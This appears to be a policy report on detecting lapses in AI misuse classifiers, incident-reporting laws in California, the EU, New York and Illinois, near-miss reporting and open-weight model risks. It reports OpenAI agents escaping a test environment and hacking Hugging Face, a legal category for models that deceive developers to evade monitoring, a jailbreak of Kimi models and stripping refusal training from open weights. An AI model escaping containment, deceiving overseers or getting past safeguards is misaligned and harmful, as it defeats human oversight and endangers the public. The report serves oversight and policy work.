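One of Anthropic's goals is an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development, in which it gathers logs of all critical activity and has AI examine them. To reach that goal, it first needs to know every place where its models run, which requires a source of information outside the logs, however well the logs are analyzed.

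### Checks that would have exposed it

Ordinary engineering checks could have revealed the contractor gap within days. This section presents them as a worked example, not as a description of what Anthropic does.

#### Reconciling the counts

The developer compares the number of requests its models answered with the number its classifiers examined. Any difference is traffic that reached a model without a check.

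A company has to compare the number of requests answered with the number the classifier examined separately for each surface. Suppose it answers 100 million requests a day, and the two totals normally differ by 1% because of retries and dropped connections. If 400,000 contractor requests skip the classifier, the difference changes by only 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. Separate totals for the contractor platform would show 400,000 requests answered and none examined.

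The two counts also need to come from independent systems. If the setting that disabled the classifier had removed the requests from both counts, both would have been zero and the comparison would have shown no problem. Anthropic had an independent count in this case because it had kept the transcripts.

This check works only if the company records every classifier run, including those that find nothing. A company that records only alerts can do a rougher check of whether the number of alerts is plausible. The retrospective review flagged 1,197 transcripts in about eleven months, or between three and four a day. If they had occurred at random at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none for three days in a row would have been about 1 in 50,000. Red-teaming comes in bursts, so a week without alerts might not indicate a problem, but a month without them on a platform used by many red-teamers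 should have led someone to ask whether the classifier was running.

Counting by surface still misses any surface that isn't on the list. To find those, the developer can measure the total output of the computers that run its models and subtract the output from every known surface. The remainder comes from unlisted surfaces, such as an old internal tool or an employee's unlogged agents.

#### Sending test prompts

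The developer regularly sends each surface where the model is used a prompt that the classifier should block. It then checks that the classifier blocked the prompt, that the system recorded an alert, and that the alert reached a reviewer. On the contractor platforms, the first test prompt would have got past the classifier and produced no alert.

A single answered test prompt is weak evidence that a classifier is not running, because working classifiers miss some prompts. If a classifier catches 95% of the prompts it should block and its errors are independent, it will miss five in a row about once in three million tries. So if the model answers all five test prompts, the classifier is almost certainly not running.

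Six models, seven configurations and three levels of exemption make 126 combinations. Testing each with five prompts a day takes 630 prompts, which software can easily send. The prompts need not contain anything hazardous, because engineers can train the classifier to block a harmless invented phrase. However, this tests only whether the classifier is connected, not whether it recognises real danger.

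Tests need to access the model the same way real users do. If an engineer had tested the contractor platform from a company account with ordinary settings, the classifier might have worked perfectly. The test has to use a normal contractor login, with whatever settings the platform attaches to it.

Test prompts and reconciliation each catch failures that the other can miss. A broken classifier that labels everything safe would pass a reconciliation check, because it still examines every request, but it would fail a test prompt. Test prompts could miss a setting that exempts one customer out of thousands, but the exemption would show up in the counts if the developer broke them down by customer.

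Consistency tests matter even when every safeguard is supposed to be on. After Anthropic launched Fable 5, a bug left one of its protections against copying the model weaker for a few days, but only on one deployment surface, so tests on other surfaces would not have detected the problem.

#### Making safeguards the default

Counts and test prompts find gaps after they have opened. A developer can prevent many of these gaps by blocking a model from answering until it has confirmation that the classifier has run. A new platform then starts with the safeguards on, and anyone who wants to remove them has to request it.

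The drawback is that a classifier fault stops the model from answering. This would affect everyone on a consumer app, including people asking for recipes. The disruption is much smaller on a contractor platform, because the raters can wait.

Exemptions would still exist because red-teamers need them. Each one could have a named owner, a list of the people it covers and an expiry date. If the internal-use setting had expired every 30 days, someone would have had to renew it about ten times, and would have seen each time that it covered tens of thousands of outside workers. Blocking and logging should also have separate switches, because a red-teamer may have a good reason to turn off blocking but hardly ever has one to turn off logging.

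Anthropic has taken some steps towards ensuring that safeguards run everywhere its models are used, mostly in response to its cybersecurity incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, says the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Because the incidents had happened in environments run by third parties, it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

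Outsiders could verify some of this without reading anyone's conversations, because reconciliation can be done with counts alone. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report, but the Trust did not request one for the August report. Anthropic said it disclosed its failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. Constantin wrote that, by mid-August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

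## Reporting incidents to authorities and the public

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the lapse on its contractor platforms. Incident-reporting laws in California and the European Union apply mostly after someone has been harmed, and Anthropic found no sign of harm. In cases like this, outsiders usually learn of a failed safeguard only if the company, or someone who works there, tells them.

### Who reports to whom

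An employee who notices a breach of the developer's policy can report it inside the company or to an authority. The developer can publish what happened, share it in confidence with other developers, or file a legally required report.

| Kind of report | Who receives it | What protects whoever reports |
|---|---|---|
| Staff report of a policy breach | A responsible executive, the board, or a public authority | Company rules against retaliation; whistleblower law for some staff |
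| Voluntary publication | Everyone | Very little, since regulators and plaintiffs can use what the company publishes |
| Sharing between developers | The other companies in the arrangement | Agreed confidentiality |
| Report required by law | California's Office of Emergency Services, the EU's AI Office or another authority | Limits on what the authority may disclose |

Since the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, Anthropic has let staff anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises not to retaliate, and complaints about the officer go to the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers staff to the company's general policy on raising concerns.

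These channels work only if somebody recognises the breach. The contractor platforms would have seemed normal to anyone who didn't know the biological classifiers should have been running.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, warning the others through the Forum is probably the best route, because each company can retrain its classifiers before the method becomes public. But the agreement doesn't bind developers outside the Forum, and the public can't tell how often members use it or what they withhold.

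A company that publishes its own account of an incident, as Anthropic did with cases of scientists evading its controls, chooses when to publish and which details to include. Anthropic closed the contractor gap in April 2026 and disclosed it in August.

### Protection for staff

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives some employees legal protection for reporting. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish or contractually silence a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

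The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but the list doesn't include journalists. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to each person who files a report and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

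These rules cover some failures that harmed nobody. The law requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so an employee who reveals that it isn't doing so is reporting a violation. If the developer promised in its framework to run classifiers on every platform, a covered employee who reported that they were off would have legal protection.

The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biosecurity evaluator clearly qualifies, but an engineer who notices a wrong setting may not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, records that late amendments removed protection for contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,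 Winshell (2025) criticized those amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. But the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's contractor platforms were best placed to notice that the model answered questions it should have refused, and most of them worked for outside vendors. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, does protect contractors. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

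### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without authorization, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
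- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, an incident that causes no harm can be reportable only if it involves a deceptive model. Help with a weapon falls under catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition lists "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon as one way a model could do this. SB 53 therefore covers radiological and nuclear weapons, for which neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor OpenAI's framework sets a threshold.

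Suppose someone uses a model's advice to make a toxin and poisons 12 people. On the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk has "materialized" only when more than 50 people are dead or badly hurt, so the developer has nothing to report. On a looser reading, any harm counts if the toxin's release could have hurt hundreds. The stricter reading seems closer to the wording, but the text doesn't rule out the looser one. The text also doesn't define "expert-level assistance", so it isn't clear whether the term includes the routine troubleshooting that a novice needs most.

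#### The exclusion for public information

Catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer whose model repeated a textbook paragraph would therefore have no duty to report, whatever the reader did with the information.

Those last words, like the fixed dates in the companies' own baselines, stop a developer from pointing to a rival's chatbot as a public source. But the exclusion covers information, while Anthropic worries about guidance over a long project. A model might combine public facts from 40 papers into a plan that isn't public, then explain why the third step failed. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies, but that argument would probably fail for the troubleshooting, which exists nowhere else.

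#### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule in SB 53 applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. If a reviewer at an AI company reads a conversation in which a user seems to be days away from releasing a pathogen, nobody has been harmed yet and the event fits none of the law's four definitions of such an incident. Any sensible company would call the police, but this part of SB 53 doesn't require it to.

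The state's reporting form asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers may add to a report later. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security and public safety. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated annual summary. A summary of one or two incidents will be hard to keep anonymous because so few companies train models of this size.

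A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 18 hours of revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty. The maximum was $10 million before the late amendments, according to the legislative analysis.

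### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents, and to report them and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, providers must also tell national authorities. The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

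In the EU, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A poisoning of 12 people might not count in California, but it would be reportable in the EU if even one of them died or fell seriously ill.

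Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets such deadlines in Commitment 9 of its safety chapter. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed.

| What the incident led to | First report due |
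|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the duty to report also covers harm that the model is "reasonably suspected" to have caused, so a provider can't wait for proof before reporting.

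An EU report is also much more detailed than a Californian one. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, it includes the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The provider has to send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

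Providers must also look for incidents by following press reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and third parties a clear way to report them. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains the Commission's reasoning that early signs of an incident are scattered and easily lost, so providers should record them before an incident occurs. A company with a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the system recorded no classifier alerts, would find it hard to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards.

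The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's data breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

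The main uncertainty in the EU is how closely a model must be connected to a harm before its provider has to report it. The phrase "indirectly leads to" could cover both an attacker who used a chatbot to translate a supplier's catalogue and one who used it to solve the one problem that had stopped the project for months. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. Providers therefore have some leeway.

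### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

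The amendments to New York's law changed the definition of an incident as well as the reporting deadline. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required reports of critical failures of technical or administrative controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this requirement and closely follows California's definition, which emphasizes harm that has already happened.

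In 2026 Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, which KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes as the first U.S. law to require third-party safety auditors. Audits could matter more for failed safeguards than another reporting deadline, because a company can only report the failures it knows about. An auditor who asked for a count of classifier runs on every platform might have found Anthropic's gap months earlier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says SB 53 inspired both the New York and the Illinois frameworks.

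### Four cases

The table applies these rules to four events at a large developer that has signed the EU Code. Illinois probably defines an incident much as California does, since their frameworks have the same origin.

| Case | California | EU | New York from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks a request for help with a weapon | No report | No report | No report |
| A tester finds a working universal jailbreak | No report | No report at the time; possibly a mention in a later incident report. Unclear: whether it could count as a cybersecurity breach | Probably no report |
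| The classifiers are off, with no known misuse | No report. Unclear: whether the company has violated its own framework | No incident report. Unclear: whether the company must update its Model Report to the AI Office | Probably no report |
| Someone carries out an attack with the model's help | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are still in danger. Unclear: attacks with 50 or fewer casualties | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Unclear: how much the model must have contributed | To the state within 72 hours. Unclear: the same small attacks as in California |

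#### The jailbreak

A contracted tester who breaks a model's safeguards harms nobody, so a developer could learn that all its biological filters share a weakness without any regulator having a right to know. In the EU, if an attacker later used that weakness to cause harm, the provider would have to report what had gone wrong with the safeguards and any related near misses it had found, so the AI Office would learn of the jailbreak after the attack.

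A jailbreak might have to be reported earlier under the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but most providers would probably conclude that the deadline doesn't apply. The Code's examples of such breaches are stolen weights and cyberattacks, and a jailbreak makes a model misbehave without giving anyone access to the computers it runs on.

#### The classifier outage

Anthropic's contractor lapse was not a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, even for the roughly four months of it that came after the law took effect, because Anthropic confirmed no misuse.

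Other parts of SB 53 might still apply, since the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. Whether a lapse like this one violates the framework depends on what the company promised for each platform and on how a court interprets a promise about "deployed" models. Under SB 53, sharing a model with a third party doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and rating a model's answers for training seems to meet that test. Even if the lapse did violate the framework, the company would be liable but SB 53 wouldn't require it to report the violation to the state.

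SB 53 also bars developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as very low in February, while the gap was still open. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and Anthropic has said it discovered the gap later. No authority appears to have alleged a violation.

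EU law offers one more way for a regulator to learn of such an outage. Before releasing a model, a signatory to the Code of Practice gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report explaining the model's risks and safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that providers must update the report as risks change. If a report described certain filters as running when they were not, the provider would probably have to correct it.

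#### The attack

All three regimes cover a large attack, and their reporting deadlines differ by days. That difference may matter less than the time it takes to connect an attack with a model. Suppose someone releases a pathogen on 1 March. Doctors first assume the outbreak is natural, and the police identify a suspect in June. They find conversations with an AI model on his laptop and tell the developer on 22 June, 113 days after the attack. A report would be due in New York by 25 June, in the EU by 2 July if someone had died, and in California by 7 July.

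California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean learning of the outbreak or learning that the model helped cause it. Only the second reading is workable, since a company can't report every outbreak in case its model was involved, but the statute doesn't specify it. The EU Code avoids this ambiguity by referring to the model's involvement.

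The developer might also be unable to check how the suspect used the model. If he used it through a company that stores no data, the only record would be on his laptop, and the report would depend on what the police chose to share.

### What has become public so far

No official summary of incidents exists yet. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and none as filed. Individual reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many, if any, the Office of Emergency Services has received. The AI Office doesn't appear to have published any reports or totals either.

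The first prominent test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. By the same standard, a safeguard against biological misuse that failed without visible harm wouldn't meet the threshold either.

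California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit had singled it out over a problem every major AI company had found, and that it had made a transparent effort to understand what its models had done.

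California's lawsuit against OpenAI is partly about disclosure. The state claims that OpenAI made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The higher number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also said the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of incidents.

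If the state's numbers are right, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents the company knew about. The only such comparison available comes from one side of a lawsuit and covers one company and one kind of failure. No comparable figure exists for failures of biological or chemical safeguards.

Outsiders can check some of a developer's other duties more easily than incident reporting, because the law requires publication for those duties, while only the state government could notice a missing incident report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published certain risk assessments it had committed to publishing.

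### Whether near misses should be reportable

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but didn't. Examples include a universal jailbreak that a tester finds before an attacker does and a classifier outage that no attacker exploits.

#### The case from aviation and laboratories

Aviation has the best-known example of why near misses are worth sharing. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in nearly the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

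NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers describe their mistakes, NASA removes anything that identifies them, and everyone in the industry can read the results. The regulator generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

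Laboratory safety is a closer parallel. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must tell the federal government if an agent escapes its containment equipment or exposes a worker, even if nobody falls ill. The government publishes yearly totals. An AI developer whose filters fail to block help with the same pathogen can wait for an infection before reporting the failure.

Learning is a strong reason to report AI near misses because catastrophes are rare. A regulator that hears only about attacks may wait years for its first report and then have one case to learn from, after many people have died. Near misses happen often enough to show which safeguards fail and why. For instance, a company could easily make the mistake of letting an exempt setting also turn off alerts. As with United's warning, a report of that mistake would most help companies that haven't made it yet.

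*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) laid the groundwork for SB 53. A summary of the report by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel mentions a possible public registry of AI incidents, similar to systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Legislators did not create such a registry. According to the Assembly analysis, the changes made to address opponents' concerns included narrowing some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm".

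#### The danger of spreading details

Attackers can learn from published incident reports. A full account of a jailbreak would let readers repeat it, and a list of the biology questions that a filter missed would show attackers where the filter is weak. They would also have reason to steal a government database of such reports.

This is a good objection to publishing everything, but it is weaker against a confidential report that leaves out what its reader doesn't need. Other developers need to know how a jailbreak works so they can block it. A regulator mostly needs to know how long the jailbreak worked, how the company found it, and whether anyone seems to have used it. The public needs less, perhaps a yearly count of incidents and the typical time taken to fix them. Anthropic described its contractor lapse in some detail without revealing anything about weapons.

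The law could reduce some of the remaining risk by letting a company fix a weakness before it files the full report. A leak would then reveal a weakness the company no longer had. Other companies might still have it, though, which is a reason to send the warning to developers before the summary goes to anyone else.

#### The danger to candor

A duty to report can also make companies less willing to look for failures. A developer that pays for rigorous red-teaming finds more jailbreaks, so it would file more reports and look worse than a careless rival. Its lawyers might advise staff to write less down or to describe a failure as a minor bug.

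The suit against OpenAI will probably strengthen such advice, because the number of incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators is now part of the state's case. But the state also complains about what OpenAI left out. Promptly reporting all 80 or more incidents would have avoided that complaint, though it might have led to the others sooner.

Aviation encourages pilots to report mistakes by offering them protection from penalties. A law could do the same for developers by waiving the penalty for a failure that the company found itself, reported on time and fixed. The comparison is imperfect because pilots' own lives are at stake and they usually don't answer to shareholders. A company could run its safeguards carelessly and rely on reporting each failure to avoid penalties. The waiver would therefore need limits, such as excluding repeated failures of the same kind.

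#### How many reports there would be

A duty to report every blocked request would be useless because almost all flags are false alarms, and it would put the names of many honest virologists in a government file.

There would be far fewer reports of failed safeguards. Anthropic estimated in 2025 how often a public jailbreak would be available. If each jailbreak lasted five days, that estimate would mean about 7 to 15 reports a year. Five developers with similar records would send 35 to 75 in total, which a small office could read carefully. If the rule also covered any required safeguard that was off for more than a week, the company would have had to report the contractor lapse within the first month, if it had noticed it.

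In August 2026, OpenAI said that California's SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Ziosi argues that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

Requiring companies to report near misses seems better than not requiring it, as long as the duty covers failed safeguards but not users' requests and the details stay confidential. The effect on companies' candor is the hardest to predict. California could test it cheaply by inviting confidential, penalty-free reports of failed safeguards for a year or two and comparing them with what auditors in Illinois find at the same companies.

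## Developers and models the controls do not cover

A developer can block, review or report only what it can see. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on their own computers or on a partner's cloud, so their software can scan each request as it arrives. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model themselves, so the developer never receives their requests.

### What a copy of the weights removes

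When a user rewords a blocked virology question until the sixth version gets an answer, the developer of a hosted model has five alerts, a stored conversation and an account it can suspend. If the user has downloaded the model instead, a classifier screens the questions only if the user installs one, and nobody else keeps a record. A developer that later learns the model answers such questions can publish a safer version but can't withdraw the old one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model for download.

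Refusal training remains in a downloaded model because it is part of the weights, but users can remove it by training the model further or editing the weights directly. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". One person with the skill to remove the refusal training can publish the altered model, and others then only need to download it.

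The equipment needed to run a model depends on its size. Meta compressed Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model it released in August 2026, to under 20 gigabytes, small enough to run on a high-end laptop, according to the model card reposted in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*. Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in November, has 501 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 500 gigabytes, so most users would have to rent a server to run it.

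Publishing stolen weights could be worse than a planned open release, because the developer of a closed model relies on filters outside the weights. Anthropic's Mythos models have biological abilities that the company offers only to vetted users, and nobody has prepared those models' weights for use without filters.

Open weights also have defensive uses. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Claude models misclassified its analysis as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

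### What other developers commit to

The table compares other developers' controls. "Not checked" leaves open whether the developer has published a rule.

| Developer | CBRN threshold | Real-time blocking | Account monitoring | Trusted access | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | A Critical Capability Level, with an alert threshold below it | Precautionary mitigations; type not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
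| xAI (Grok) | Risk tiers; no CBRN figure disclosed | Classifiers on CBRN topics | Real-time monitoring; can revoke accounts | Possible for trusted partners and governments | To authorities when the law requires it |
| Meta (Muse Spark) | High and Critical, for chemical and biological weapons | Refusal training and systems that stop high-risk answers | Monitors whether its mitigations still work | Described for cybersecurity; not among its biology mitigations | Critical incidents, "as appropriate" |
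| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral (open-weight models) | Not checked | None that binds a downloaded copy | None on downloaded copies | Anyone can download | Not checked |

Google has taken the same precautionary approach as Anthropic and OpenAI. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, reports that Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for CBRN weapons but deployed mitigations on both. Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind called its estimates of the possible harm "highly uncertain" because of a lack of historical data.

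ConductAtlas reports that before general release, Google requires a corporate governance body to approve a safety case, which is an argument that Google has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on their own judgment with little external accountability.

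xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) promises heightened safeguards when a user's prompts demonstrate an intent to develop or use such weapons. An attacker can simply leave the intent out, so the classifiers on CBRN topics probably matter more. In xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), the company reports that an outside firm, LatchBio, found Grok 4.6 the strongest model it tested at refusing disguised and hazardous tasks while still completing routine biology.

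Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had given failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranked Mistral last. The index grades a company's safety practices as a whole, so xAI could fail it and still have a model that reliably refuses dangerous biology requests.

Meta publishes a passing score, which Anthropic and OpenAI have avoided doing. In the example given in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, at least 80% of a model's answers on the BioTIER test must be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% when testers apply a typical set of jailbreaks. The second figure is low, since a model could pass even if it gave unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under jailbreaks. But outsiders can see that it is low and argue for a higher one, which they can't do with a standard like "sufficiently minimize".

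In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* acknowledged that the company could not rule out High chemical and biological capability in that model without mitigations. Meta released it as a hosted product after judging that its mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. A month later, Meta was planning to open the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. For an open release, Meta's framework calls for testing mitigations against attackers who can retrain the model. Filters on Meta's servers would not protect downloaded weights, and attackers could probably undo refusal training. Meta would need a safeguard that survives retraining or good evidence that the model was below High without mitigations.

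### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

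The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months. According to the analysis, private tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through hosting companies, some of which may serve a degraded version.

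### What biological tests have found

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including Beam, on four tests of biological knowledge. In three of the tests, each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. A random guess succeeds about 7% of the time with four statements and almost never with ten, which helps explain why the expert scores look so low.

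| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | Practical virology | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of weapons concern | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

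All 13 models scored above the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the lowest scored 48.3%. Muse Glimmer, the model that fits on a laptop, scored 52.3% in Meta's own run. The models also refused few questions. On World-Class Biology, Beam declined 4.9%, and only one other model declined more. These are legitimate research questions, so a low refusal rate is not a flaw, but Claude Fable 5.2 would probably block many of them.

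These are scores on written questions, so they don't show that the models can guide a novice through laboratory work.

There is less evidence on safeguards. In Reflection AI's own tests across all kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Mindgard, a security testing company, bypassed the safety rules of two Kimi models in July 2026 and got them to discuss biological weapons, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, said it was reviewing the findings. A jailbreak matters less for models like these than for Claude, because users who run them privately can remove the refusals instead.

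### Why the general lag does not settle the biological one

An index averages over many subjects, and the lag varies between them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and at about seven months for a visual test based on assembling furniture. It gives no separate figure for biology. Reflection AI's scores don't provide one either, because the company compared Beam only with other open models.

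Those scores do suggest that general biological ability is a poor guide to knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Kimi K3 beat Beam by almost 11 points on molecular biology, but Beam came first on the pathogen test. That test has only 100 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives each score a margin of error of roughly five points. Beam's first place is therefore weak evidence that it knows the most about pathogens, but the margin of error is less likely to explain why Kimi K3's lead of almost 11 points disappeared.

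Developers' choices about training data can also affect how far open models lag in biology. Removing virology from a strong open model's training data could widen the lag, while training a weaker open model heavily on laboratory protocols could narrow it.

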